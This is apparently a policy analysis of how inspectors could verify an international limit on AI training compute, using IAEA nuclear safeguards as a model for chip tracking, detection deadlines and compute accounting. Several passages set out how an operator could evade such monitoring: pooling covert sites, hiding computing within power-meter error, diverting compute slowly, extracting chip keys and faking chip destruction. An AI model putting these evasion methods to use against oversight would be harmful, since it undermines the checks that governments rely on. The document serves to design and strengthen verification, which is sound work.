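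The estimates also depend on how fast the operator runs the chips. Many chips run faster when they calculate with less precise numbers. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit numbers and 50% of peak speed, which they call realistic but optimistic. They calculate that 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would then need 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. On the same assumptions, each chip in the invented data centre would do 10^15 useful operations a second instead of 4 × 10^14, and the 29 days would shrink to less than 12. The IAEA plans for a well-prepared state, and by the same logic an AI inspectorate should base its estimates on the fastest speed the operator could plausibly achieve, rather than its usual speed.

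The deadline for detection also depends on which chips inspectors count, because developers can pool the chips in several data centres for a single run. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 20 sites with 5,000 chips each doing the work of one site with 100,000. They think a state could easily accept a 30% higher cost to hide the run. At the example's speeds, one site alone would need 579 days to reach 10^26 FLOP, while all 20 together would need about 38 days if the extra cost took the form of extra time. An inspectorate that set a separate deadline for each site would therefore allow about fifteen times too long.

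This is a good reason to copy the IAEA's move to planning for the state as a whole. The deadline should be based on all the chips a state could bring together, including any it could use abroad. It is less clear that an inspectorate should copy the other half of the policy and relax checks at declared sites when it finds no sign of hidden ones, because a state could commit the whole violation at a declared data centre, whereas a declared nuclear plant is often only the first step towards a weapon.

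### Why the deadline falls before the end of the run

A finished model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, is a two-terabyte file. An ordinary data-centre connection of 10 gigabits per second could send it to another country in 27 minutes. After that, shutting down the chips would not remove the model. Unlike stolen plutonium, which inspectors can weigh and take back once they find it, weights can be copied, so a government that hands over one copy can't prove that it has kept no others.

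*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) considers an agreement between the United States and China much like the invented one. Daley argues that monitoring provides "information, not a warning" if it detects a prohibited run only after the developer has trained and copied the model. He therefore wants monitoring during training, a rapid way to challenge suspicious activity, and consequences that increase in steps, such as tighter inspection or the loss of market access.

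Detecting a violation late would still be of some use. The other state could strengthen its defences, speed up its own work or impose a penalty, and the prospect of these responses might discourage some violations. Late detection might be enough for an agreement meant only to avoid surprises, but not for one meant to prevent certain models from existing, because the developer would still have the model.

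A model usually needs more work after its first training run before it is ready for use, but it would be unwise for inspectors to rely on that extra time. The IAEA leaves transport and assembly out of its conversion times, and here the extra stage might be very short. The draft by Scher and colleagues would allow at most 10^23 FLOP of further training for an existing model, which 100,000 of the example's chips could complete in only 42 minutes.

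Inspectors who find an undeclared run before it crosses the threshold may be unable to show a violation. The hypothetical agreement requires developers to declare only runs that they plan to take above 10^26 FLOP. If inspectors found an undeclared run that had reached half that amount, the operator could say that it had always meant to stop at 9 × 10^25. Inspectors would have no violation to report until the run crossed the threshold, and by then the model would be nearly finished.

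The draft by Scher and colleagues largely avoids this by setting the reporting threshold at a hundredth of the banned level. An unreported run becomes a violation once it passes 10^22 FLOP, when it still has 99% of the computing to do before it reaches the banned level. If the invented agreement had a reporting threshold of 10^24 FLOP, the 100,000 chips would cross it in about seven hours, and inspectors would have more than 28 days left to act.

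### Leaving time to respond

Finding a run doesn't stop it. Somebody has to analyse the data, decide whether to accuse another state, get into the building and persuade the operator or its government to switch off the chips. If a run begins just after a check, the worst case is that nobody notices until the next one. So to be sure of stopping the run in time, inspectors need:

interval between checks + time to respond ≤ run time

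This example assumes that the response takes 14 days: three for analysis, three to agree on a challenge, one to gain access, two to inspect and five for governments to act. That is optimistic by the standards of nuclear diplomacy. The table compares the result for a threshold of 10^26 with the sampling rule, under which inspectors check at least twice in the time a violation takes.

| Chips | Run time | Longest interval under the sampling rule | Longest interval with a 14-day response |
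|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 289 days | 145 days | 275 days |
| 100,000 | 29 days | 14 days | 15 days |
| 1,000,000 | 2.9 days | 1.4 days | None |

The two methods happen to agree for 100,000 chips, but the sampling rule is misleading for a million. Inspectors who followed it could detect every violation halfway through the run and still never stop one, because the run would be over before the governments had met. More frequent checks don't help when the response alone takes longer than the run. These intervals also apply only to checks that would reveal the computing itself.

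Deterrence is less demanding. An inspectorate might aim for a 90% chance of detecting a run before it ends, the 2001 *Safeguards Glossary*'s figure for a "high" detection probability. If the chance of detection is the same every day, it would have to be about 0.8% a day for a 289-day run, 8% for a 29-day run and 55% for a 2.9-day run.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) reaches a similar result with a mathematical model of a pause in AI development, in which the follower may break out of the pause and try to catch up with the leader. The monitoring needed to deter this is inversely proportional to the time the follower needs to catch up. In the main example, that time is 12 months. A follower with as much computing power as the leader needs only 4.4 months, so deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. The catch-up time also shrinks as the pause goes on, so an inspection schedule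 that was adequate when the states signed might not be adequate two years later.

The draft by Scher and colleagues relies little on periodic inspection. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility under continuous verification. This makes sense because 100,000 chips could reach the 10^24 limit in seven hours. The draft would also speed up the response by requiring the operator to power off chips if the inspectorate could not confirm that they were complying. Some chips might also have a mechanism for disabling them remotely. Governments could then argue about the evidence while the chips were idle.

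For suspected secret sites, the draft relies on challenge inspections. The state would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours of a decision by the agreement's executive council. But the council would decide by consensus, and its first two members would be the United States and China, so either could block or delay an inspection on its own territory. The 24-hour limit would be fast enough for small sites, because a hidden site would need about 29,000 of the example's chips to complete a 10^24 run in that time. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could probably locate sites with as few as 10,000 H100s, and Koopmanschap and Barten put the limit of reliable satellite detection at about the same size. Smaller sites are harder to find, but they would take longer to complete the run, which gives inspectors more time.

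Inspectors have much more time before a run begins. In a similar draft treaty on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Article IV gives the inspecting body 30 days to review a declared run and lets it extend the period. A month-long review would be useless after a fast run had started, but it works beforehand because the developer has to wait. An agreement can also slow the run itself. Scher and colleagues would let the inspectorate limit how fast chips operate, and halving the speed doubles all the times in the table. They also consider the more drastic step of decommissioning existing chips and the factories that make them, after which a country might need a decade or more to rebuild.

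Tight deadlines require frequent checks, which produce more false alarms. For its statistical tests on nuclear material, the IAEA usually accepts a false alarm rate of up to 5%. At that rate, a site checked every two weeks would produce about one false alarm a year, and a site checked daily would produce about 18. That is close to the limit of 20 challenge inspections a year that the draft by Scher and colleagues sets for any one country. If every alarm automatically stopped the chips, the operator would lose working time with each one, and its government would soon ask for a less sensitive test. Kuperman and colleagues report that frequent false alarms at nuclear plants can lead operators to ignore the alarms or switch off the detection system.

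Governments must decide how much of this risk to accept, because no calculation can settle it. Daley recalls that in 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. Each number reflected how much uncertainty a government would accept, not a finding from seismology. The treaty the two countries signed that year left out underground tests, which would have needed the inspections. An AI agreement would have to settle how large a run inspectors must be able to detect, how quickly and with what probability. The length of a run rules out some answers. If a state can finish a run in three days and its rivals need two weeks to respond, negotiators would have to lengthen the run or shorten the response before arguing about how often inspectors should visit.

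## How could inspectors keep track of AI chips?

Every run time calculated so far depends on how many chips a state can bring together, so an inspectorate would need a count it could trust. Chips are the part of AI development that most resembles sealed nuclear material, because they are solid objects that stay the same between visits and each can carry its own number. In one way they are easier to track than plutonium, since an operator can't split one between containers. But a chip is useful only while it is running, and it needs power, cooling, network cables and technicians to replace it when it fails, so inspectors couldn't seal it in a can for ten years.

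### Recognising a chip

A serial number on the casing is the simplest way to identify a chip, but it is also the easiest to fake. A better way uses a secret number, called a private key, that the manufacturer builds into the chip. The inspector sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with the key, and the inspector checks the signature against the manufacturer's list. A dummy with a copied label would fail because it lacks the key, and a recording of an old answer would fail because the random number is new each time.

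A correct answer shows only that the key is present. Scher and Thiergart consider protecting the key to be the main security problem, since anyone who extracted it could make the chip appear to be somewhere else. According to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), Nvidia supports the signed reports used in its own tracking tool only on its Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, so inspectors might have to identify older chips by labels and physical marks.

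Inspectors wouldn't have to test every chip. Suppose the operator of the invented data centre lists 100,000 chips, of which 1,000 are missing or fake. If inspectors receive the list first and then pick 300 entries at random, they have a 95% chance of finding at least one bad entry. If only 100 are bad, they need to pick about 3,000 for the same chance. Whether 1,000 missing chips matter depends on the agreement. On their own, those chips would take almost eight years to perform 10^26 FLOP but only 29 days to perform 10^24.

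### From the factory to the shredder

The table combines nuclear practice with proposals for tracking chips. Much of it is inference, since no existing agreement lays down these steps.

| Stage | What would establish identity | What would preserve it |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacture | A count of good and rejected chips, with a record of serial numbers and keys | A locked store with cameras |
| Shipment | The sender's list of serial numbers | Seals and trackers on crates, and a check on arrival |
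| Installation | A count of the racks and signed answers from a random sample | Cameras at the exits, tamper-evident enclosures, location checks |
| Repair | A record of each chip removed and its replacement | A locked store for failed chips |
| Resale | Matching reports from buyer and seller | Seals in transit and a new count at the buyer's site |
| Destruction | A last check of the serial number, key and physical marks | An inspector who watches until the chip is in pieces |

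Some chips on every silicon wafer fail testing at the factory. Inspectors would have to account for these too, or the factory could write off working chips as scrap.

Chips are harder to follow once they leave the factory. Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Tavenner (*Should We Track AI Chips?*, 2026) that a chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user. Each sale is an opportunity to divert it. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes the traditional solution, which was expensive and open to abuse: employees watched a production run, followed the chips to their destination and accounted for every sealed crate. US authorities have also hidden trackers in some high-risk shipments, according to a Reuters report quoted in Reason's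 *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). Seals and trackers are especially useful in transit because a chip that is switched off can't transmit any data itself.

Repairs would probably cause inspectors the most daily trouble. If 5% of the chips at the invented site failed each year, technicians would replace about 14 a day, and they would break seals on the racks too often for inspectors to investigate each case. It makes more sense to let technicians work freely inside the hall, watch the exits, and keep failed chips in a locked store until an inspector has seen them. Otherwise someone could report working chips as failed and sell them, and the site could lose 5,000 a year that way.

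An operator could also cheat when destroying chips. A dead chip can't sign anything to prove its identity, so the operator could shred a worthless part with a copied label and keep the real chip. Photographs of the chip's surface marks, taken at installation, would make this swap harder, much as the random scratches inside a metal seal make the seal harder to replace with a copy.

### Visits or signals?

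Once the chips are installed, inspectors can check them in person or have the chips report their location. Scher and Thiergart think physical inspections could begin immediately, with inspectors counting chips and setting up cameras to make sure that none are removed. This requires access to the building. Location reports don't require a visit and might reveal only roughly where a chip is, which a secretive state may prefer. But they require new chips or an added processor, and probably better protection against tampering.

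The most promising kind of location report relies on the time a signal takes to travel. A trusted server sends the chip a message and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre cover about 200 km in a millisecond, so a chip that replies over fibre within a millisecond is at most 100 km of cable away. The operator can add a delay to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make the signal travel faster. However, a device near the server could reply in the chip's place if it had the chip's stolen key.

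This method is accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to a CSET figure reported by Voltgrid News. That is enough to show that a chip in Singapore hasn't gone to Shanghai, but not to show that it is still in the hall where inspectors counted it.

CSET compared timed signals with satellite positioning, network-based methods, inventory software and inspections in person, by video or by mail. Feldgoise told Tavenner that only timed signals and physical inspections were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable enough. His team then simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than timed signals.

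That is a good argument for using signals to enforce export controls, where the opponent is usually a smuggler. It is much weaker for a treaty, where the opponent may be a government that has its own chip laboratories and can spend years trying to extract keys. A treaty inspector also needs to know which building a chip is in, and a camera at the door is better for that.

An inspectorate relying on signals would also need a rule for chips that don't respond. They may be broken, unplugged or on their way to another country. If inspectors treated every unresponsive chip as missing until somebody found it, ordinary failures at the invented site would add about 100 cases a week.

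Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, are similarly cautious about technology. They describe six largely independent layers of verification, three technical and three based on people. The technical layers use security features inside chips, devices that intercept data passing between chips, and sensors such as power meters. Baker and colleagues expect operators to be able to get around all three until research makes substantial progress. Tamper-proof server enclosures, the closest thing to a sealed container for working chips, are among the items still to be designed and manufactured. The other three layers are whistleblower programmes, national intelligence and interviews with staff. These could provide some assurance with relatively little preparation.

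So an agreement signed soon would have to start with visits, counts and cameras. If the compute threshold is high, monthly counts could be frequent enough, because anyone who removes chips needs time to install and run them somewhere else. At a threshold of 10^24 FLOP, inspectors would have to watch the exits continuously, because 10,000 of the example's chips could reach it in under three days.

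### The first inventory

Continuity of knowledge needs a starting point, and owners already have millions of chips that no inspector has ever counted. Scher and Thiergart suggest that owners could declare their chips for inspectors to check, or that inspectors could monitor the factories. Monitoring factories works only for new chips. For the rest, inspectors could compare the declarations with manufacturers' records:

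unlocated chips = chips made − chips found by inspectors − chips with proof of destruction

Suppose the records show 20 million chips, close to Epoch AI's estimate of the world total. Inspectors find 19.2 million, and owners prove that they destroyed 300,000, which leaves half a million unaccounted for. Smugglers may have taken some, others may be in small clusters that nobody had to declare, and some may be bookkeeping errors. A 2% error in the production total would amount to 400,000 chips, but that many real chips in one place could perform 10^26 FLOP in about a week. The first inventory will almost certainly leave a gap like this, and governments would have to decide how large a gap they can tolerate.

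Unique chip identities make it harder to borrow chips from another site for an inspection, because a chip that signed in at two data centres would attract attention. Detecting this requires one list covering all sites. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, recommends combining timed location checks with a central chip registry, for the narrower purpose of export control.

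Tracking chips from the factory would also make the missing chips a smaller share of the total over time. If production brought the total to 60 million chips and every new one entered the registry, the missing half million would fall from 2.5% of the total to less than 1%. But the missing chips could still do as much computing as before until they wore out.

An amnesty would probably be necessary as well. Companies that declared smuggled chips would be admitting to having them, so without an amnesty they would have good reason to omit the chips that inspectors most need to find.

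### How many chips have been smuggled?

Since 2022, the United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China, but nobody tracks chips well. Tavenner cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025. If those chips were all in one place and as fast as the chips in the example, they could perform 10^26 FLOP in under a week.

Nobody knows how many AI chips have been smuggled. Prosecutors and journalists have exposed more than ten smuggling schemes, which together give a minimum, and researchers have built statistical models from those cases. Feldgoise says it makes a big difference whether 50% or 90% of the smuggling remains hidden. For every 100 chips in the known cases, the total would be 200 if 50% is hidden and 1,000 if 90% is hidden.

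*Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026), a report from the non-profit C4ADS, uses Chinese government records, Southeast Asian trade data and corporate records to trace how restricted Nvidia chips probably reach Chinese users. The routes include purchases by universities and shipments through Southeast Asia.

On 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the US Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026). According to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026), this was the first time he had acknowledged that Nvidia's advanced chips had been smuggled to China. In his written statement (*Statement of Jensen Huang*, 2026), he said he believed Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it thought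 would divert them to China. He added that "no company alone can stop smuggling".

A first inventory of AI chips built from sales records could be incomplete, because the manufacturer's records may end with the first buyer. Nvidia reportedly put Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company suspected of sending chips to China, on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but Megaspeed went on receiving chips from other Nvidia customers. Senators pressed Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang about Megaspeed at a hearing. McGuire (2026) writes in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* that Huang "could not, or would not" say how many chips had been diverted.

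The smuggling estimates don't show how many chips would be missing from a treaty inventory. Under US export controls, a restricted chip in China is a violation wherever it is installed. Under the hypothetical agreement, the same chip would be allowed if China declared it and inspectors could find it. An undeclared chip in Texas would be missing from the inventory even if nobody had smuggled it.

### Chip-location rules in late 2026

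On 16 November 2026, McGuire reports, the US administration issued rules that require a licence to export AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, and that stop China from renting large quantities of chips it isn't allowed to buy. Two weeks later, Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that rent out AI chips) outside the United States to use its location tool, Fleet Intelligence, but gave no date for the requirement. The tool already covered more than 100,000 chips, about 0.5% of the world total by Epoch AI's estimate.

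A bill called the Chip Security Act would require some form of location verification for exported chips. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists the draft's options as facility inspections, company attestations and timed signals. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March. But Bill Foster, a congressman who co-sponsored the bill, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could do it.

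The bill wasn't yet law in early December. In November, Congress was considering adding it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, reports that the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed on 3 December to attach three export-control bills.

*Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes a version of the bill that a House committee passed in March. The bill would give the government up to a year after enactment to require a security mechanism, and "periodic" on-site audits would count as one. Rehman, who disclaims legal expertise, objects that operators could move chips before the auditors arrived unless visits were random or at very short notice. The objection is sound, and nuclear inspectors use short-notice visits for the same reason.

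Even a stricter law would be only a partial model for a treaty, because the United States would be checking chips abroad with an American company's tool. China would have no reason to trust that arrangement as evidence about American data centres. A treaty would need servers and lists of keys that both sides could inspect.

### Looking for hidden data centres

An inventory covers only declared chips, so inspectors would also have to look for undeclared sites. Scher and Thiergart would look for both chips and data centres but put more effort into chips. They argue that secret data centres may be hard to detect and that developers could pool many of them, whereas the supply chain for chips is narrow enough to monitor.

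Electricity use gives a rough idea of what a search could find. Assume that each chip needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment:

- 100,000 chips would draw 140 megawatts, which requires large electrical and cooling equipment that satellites can photograph.
- 10,000 chips would draw 14 megawatts, which an operator could hide among the normal demand of a large industrial plant.
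- 1,000 chips would draw 1.4 megawatts and could fit in an ordinary commercial building.

Satellite images and power records can also mislead inspectors. A cryptocurrency mine or an ordinary data centre may look much like an AI data centre from above, and an operator could generate its own power to stay out of the grid's records. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images and open-source information as less robust supplements to their six layers of verification. This seems right, since inspectors would still need to visit a site that looked suspicious in an image.

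Inspectors using supply-chain evidence would start with purchases. If a company bought more chip memory, transformers and cooling equipment than its declared sites could explain, inspectors would have reason to ask questions. Kondi's work suggests that outsiders can learn a lot from trade and corporate records. But these records describe past transactions, and the chips may have moved since.

People may be the best source on a well-hidden site, because somebody has to build it, wire it and keep it running. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use, but their value depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal those people are. A state could keep the group small or recruit it from the military, so a lack of reports would be very weak evidence of compliance.

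### Why a tracked chip can still be misused

A chip's location doesn't show who is using it or what for. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore, which could be running cloud services for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China.

This is already a practical problem for export controls. In Hendrix's (2026) *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, cites reports that Chinese developers were remotely using advanced American chips located in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. This required no smuggling, so a location check would have found every chip where it was supposed to be.

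An AI agreement would face a harder version of this problem, because the violator could be the chips' rightful owner, as in the hypothetical data centre. Still, inspectors could use a verified inventory to calculate the most computing the chips could do in a month, and ask the operator to account for it.

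## Can computing be accounted for as nuclear material is?

Inspectors could account for a data centre's computing much as they account for the plutonium in a plant, but they could not check the account against a closing stock, because computing leaves no material to measure. They would have to rely on estimates of how much computing the chips had done. If those estimates were off by 10%, an operator might complete a forbidden training run a little at a time within the margin of error.

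### How nuclear accounting works

A plant's operator divides it into material balance areas. The IAEA's 2022 glossary defines these as areas where it is possible to determine how much material enters and leaves and, when necessary, how much is inside. A state can ask for a special area around a process step that involves commercial secrets, so that inspectors can account for the material without studying the step. AI developers would probably want similar areas around their training clusters.

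The operator keeps a running total called the book inventory, which is the last measured stock plus recorded arrivals and minus recorded departures. From time to time, usually once a year, the operator measures what is actually there, which gives the physical inventory. The difference between the two is material unaccounted for, or MUF:

MUF = opening inventory + increases − decreases − closing inventory

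Suppose a plant starts the year with 500 kg of plutonium, receives 700 kg and ships 690 kg. According to its books, 510 kg should remain. If the operator measures 504 kg, the material unaccounted for (MUF) is 6 kg.

Material unaccounted for (MUF) should be zero when the material consists of separate items, such as fuel assemblies, and any other result needs investigating. A nonzero MUF is normal in plants that handle liquids or powders, because measurements are imprecise and material sticks to pipes and filters. Inspectors therefore compare the MUF with the expected measurement error.

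*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) likens a registry of chips to nuclear material accounting. The comparison works for the chips, which inspectors can count one by one. But inspectors would have to estimate the computing that the chips do, as they estimate the liquid in a reprocessing plant, and their estimate would almost never match the records exactly.

### Why a 1% error matters

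The IAEA expects an error of about 0.2% in the material balance of a uranium enrichment plant and 1% in that of a plant that separates plutonium from spent fuel. At a large plant, even 1% is a lot of plutonium. Japan's Rokkasho plant was designed to process 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year, containing about 8 tonnes of plutonium, and 1% of that is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities.

The 80 kg is a standard deviation, so the MUF of an honest plant would fall within 80 kg of zero about two-thirds of the time. To limit false alarms to 5%, inspectors would have to ignore any shortfall below about 132 kg, which is 1.645 standard deviations. To have a 95% chance of exceeding that level, a real loss would have to be another 132 kg larger:

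smallest loss detected 95% of the time = (1.645 + 1.645) × 80 kg ≈ 263 kg

Kuperman and colleagues give a slightly lower figure of 246 kg for a plant of this size, which is still enough for about 30 bombs. A state that took only 8 kg would set off the alarm about 6% of the time, hardly more often than a state that took nothing.

According to Kuperman and colleagues, the IAEA acknowledged that it couldn't reliably detect the loss of one significant quantity through accounting and adopted a goal based on what its measurements could achieve. They see this as lowering the standard until the existing system could meet it. This is a fair criticism of accounting on its own, but the agency also uses seals, cameras and short-notice inspections because it knows the accounts aren't precise enough.

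### The missing plutonium at Tokai-mura

A plant at Tokai-mura in Japan started making reactor fuel from plutonium and uranium in 1988, and plutonium powder soon began sticking to the inside of the gloveboxes, the sealed enclosures where the work was done. Kuperman and colleagues report that by 1994 the plant's material unaccounted for (MUF), the difference between its recorded and measured inventory, had grown to about 69 kg.

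The operator, PNC, could measure the stuck plutonium without dismantling anything, but the measurements were imprecise and contributed to an overall uncertainty of about 15%. Fifteen per cent of 69 kg is about 10 kg, more than a significant quantity. So even if all the missing plutonium was in the gloveboxes, the IAEA could not rule out that somebody had taken enough for a bomb.

The IAEA wanted PNC to cut the gloveboxes open and measure the plutonium directly. PNC resisted until an American campaign group, the Nuclear Control Institute, made the shortfall public in 1994. PNC then spent $100 million shutting down the plant, recovering the material and replacing old gloveboxes. In November 1996 it announced that less than 10 kg remained unaccounted for.

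PNC took more than two years to largely resolve the gap in its plutonium accounts, compared with a detection goal of one month. It could do so because most of the plutonium was still in the building and could be recovered from the gloveboxes. An AI inspectorate with a similar gap in its accounts could not resolve it this way, because computing leaves no comparable material to recover.

### Closing the balance more often

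One remedy is near-real-time accounting, in which the operator keeps detailed inventory data up to date and shares them with the IAEA almost immediately. Inspectors can then close a balance about once a week instead of once a year. A plant like Rokkasho would handle about 154 kg of plutonium in a week, so a 1% error would be only about 1.5 kg. If this were the only error, inspectors could detect a sudden loss of about 5 kg.

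Marvin Miller of MIT made a similar case in 1990, showing that weekly inventories could reveal the abrupt loss of one significant quantity. But Kuperman and colleagues note that a full inventory of a large plant takes about a week, including cleaning out the equipment. The operator would instead have to use instruments to estimate what was still inside, and one such system at Rokkasho reportedly had a 6% error. With just 100 kg of plutonium in the equipment, that would add an error of 6 kg, four times the 1.5 kg.

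More frequent accounts also have to lead to action. In 2001 the operator of Britain's Thorp reprocessing plant and Euratom, the European nuclear inspectorate, described near-real-time accounting there as "fully operational". In 2005 the operator discovered that a pipe had been leaking for nine months, spilling liquid that contained about 190 kg of plutonium. The first sign of the leak appeared in the accounts, but only about eight months after it began.

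A data centre would be easier in this respect. Meters and software logs work automatically, so inspectors could close an account every day without stopping the chips or cleaning anything out. But each daily account might contain the same mistake.

### An account for computing

Scher and Thiergart describe the aim of compute accounting as showing that too few unverified chip operations remain for anyone to have committed a violation. In its simplest form, the calculation is:

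unaccounted computing = (chips × peak speed × time × share of peak speed used) − verified workloads

Verified workloads are jobs that inspectors have confirmed, for instance by re-running parts of them. Over 30 days, the 100,000 chips in the invented data centre would perform about 1.04 × 10^26 FLOP at 40% of their peak speed. If inspectors verified jobs totalling 9.4 × 10^25 FLOP, about 10^25 FLOP, or a tenth of the agreement's threshold, would be unaccounted for.

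Inspectors would get the number of chips from their inventory. They could check the peak speed by comparing the chips with known reference chips, or even by scanning their circuits in case the manufacturer was helping the operator cheat. The share of peak speed that the chips actually reach is much harder to establish. Baker and colleagues say there is no simple way to work out a chip's rate of computation, even with physical measurements, and that utilisation ranges from below 1% to around 90%.

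Inspectors can't avoid the problem by assuming that a site always runs at full speed. At that speed, the hypothetical site could perform 2.6 × 10^26 FLOP in 30 days. An honest operator running it at 40% would be unable to account for 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP and would appear to break the agreement every month.

The table shows how some ordinary sources of error could affect the account. The amounts are illustrative.

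| Source of error | How it arises | Possible effect over 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| Idle time | Chips wait for data, for other chips or for customers | If the operator reports three working days as idle, inspectors miss 10^25 FLOP |
| Failures | After a crash, the operator returns to the last checkpoint and repeats the lost work | If crashes cost an hour a day, about 4 × 10^24 FLOP produce no lasting result |
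| Repeated operations | During training, chips recalculate some results to save memory | A run that needs 10^25 FLOP might use 1.5 × 10^25 |
| Estimated utilisation | Engineers find ways to use the chips more efficiently | If inspectors assume 40% and the true figure is 44%, they miss 10^25 FLOP |

All of these happen at honest data centres, so a dishonest operator could plausibly use them as excuses. Nuclear inspectors face the same problem. In January 2003 Japan admitted that an older reprocessing plant at Tokai had recovered 206 kg less plutonium than the spent fuel it received should have contained. A few months later Japan reduced the discrepancy to 59 kg, attributing 106 kg to liquid waste, 29 kg to radioactive decay and 12 kg to pieces of fuel cladding. Kuperman and colleagues question how anyone could know those amounts so precisely. But the waste and cladding at least existed, while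 an operator who blamed missing computing on crashes would have only its logs as evidence.

### Three ways to keep the account

Baker and colleagues propose three methods, all using sensors outside the chips. Each would need protection against sensor tampering and a separate way to verify the declared workloads.

The first method counts the hours that chips are active and assumes that the declared jobs ran as efficiently as possible. In 30 days the hypothetical site has 72 million chip-hours. If inspectors assumed that chips could reach at most 50% of peak speed, they would calculate that 1.04 × 10^26 FLOP of verified work needed 57.6 million chip-hours. The other 14.4 million would be unexplained, and would be enough for 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP. An honest operator would therefore appear to have completed a quarter of a forbidden run each month, just because its software was less efficient than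 the inspectors assumed.

Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors could reduce such false alarms by assuming the best efficiency that operators achieve in practice, rather than a large overestimate, and by giving less efficient operators technical help. Such help would be awkward between rivals, since it would let the other side train AI faster. They acknowledge that it would transfer technology, but say that financial compensation could partly make up for this and that the possible gains are limited, because training commonly reaches about 50% efficiency already.

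With the second method, inspectors would estimate the number of operations from measurements such as electricity use. They would also cap the ratio of operations a chip performs to operations the declared job needs, so that an operator could not hide other work by claiming large amounts of recalculation. The cap suits inference (running a finished model), which normally involves no recalculation. For training, banning recalculation entirely would be expensive.

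The third method relies on a physical signature, such as the pattern of a chip's electricity use over time. Inspectors would accept only those chip-hours whose pattern matched a verified job. Some evidence suggests that these patterns can identify the type of work. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, distinguished training from inference and from non-AI work with 97% accuracy on a single Nvidia H200 chip, when nobody was trying to disguise the work. But identifying the type of work doesn't measure how much was done. Baker and colleagues warn that an operator might be able to compress a job into fewer chip-hours while keeping its signature, and use the time saved for something else.

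An inspectorate could combine most of these methods, but the first two make incompatible assumptions about training. The most efficient training usually repeats some operations, while the strictest version of the second method assumes that no operations are repeated.

### How much can a power meter show?

Every operation uses electricity, so measuring it seems the obvious way to account for computing. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) assumed a perfect, tamper-proof meter and asked how much undeclared work an operator could add before the total energy became suspicious.

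An operator can hide a lot of computing from a verifier who estimates it from energy use, because the energy needed for each operation varies widely and the operator controls many of the causes of this variation. Tests on Nvidia's A100 chips demonstrated that an operator could hide work equal to at least 41% of a machine's declared capacity. The calculated upper limit was 116%, which is above 100% because undeclared work may use a faster type of arithmetic than the declared work. This limit is deliberately pessimistic, since it assumes that the hidden operations use as little energy as possible, and such operations compute nothing useful.

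With extra information and narrower assumptions about the hidden work, the limit fell to 5.9%. Inspectors would have to know how fast the chips were running, and no method for measuring this is ready to use. They would also have to re-run the declared work on very similar hardware, and the hidden work would have to resemble AI calculations that Kimpson and colleagues had measured.

The experiments covered individual chips, and the paper doesn't extend the formula to a whole data centre. As a rough guide, 5.9% of the invented site's peak capacity over 30 days is 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP. An operator who could hide that much every month would reach the threshold in about six and a half months.

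Measuring for longer wouldn't help the inspectors. Random noise in a meter averages out over time, but the amount of work that could be hidden grows in proportion to the length of the record. Kimpson and colleagues therefore recommend combining power measurements with others, such as signals that reveal a chip's speed.

### Diverting a little at a time

The difference between random and persistent errors matters most when an operator cheats slowly. Suppose the operator of the invented data centre diverts 10^25 FLOP in each of ten 30-day periods, reaching the 10^26 threshold at the end. Suppose also that the inspectors know the verified workloads exactly, but that their estimate of total computing has a standard deviation of 10%.

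Ten percent of one period's total is 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP, slightly more than the amount diverted. To limit false alarms to 5%, inspectors would raise the alarm only if unaccounted computing exceeded 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP. The test would therefore detect the operator's diversion only about 25% of the time.

Inspectors could add up the ten periods and test the total, as the IAEA does when it calculates cumulative MUF. The total diverted computing would be ten times the amount for one period. If the errors were independent, they would partly cancel, and the standard deviation would grow only by a factor of about 3.2, the square root of ten. If the errors were systematic, for instance because inspectors always underestimated how efficiently the chips ran, the standard deviation would also grow tenfold, and the extra data would not help inspectors detect the diversion.

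| Test, with 5% false alarms | Chance of detecting the diversion |
|---|---|
| One 30-day period | 25% |
| Ten periods together, independent errors | 92% |
| Ten periods together, equal random and systematic errors of about 7% each | 37% |
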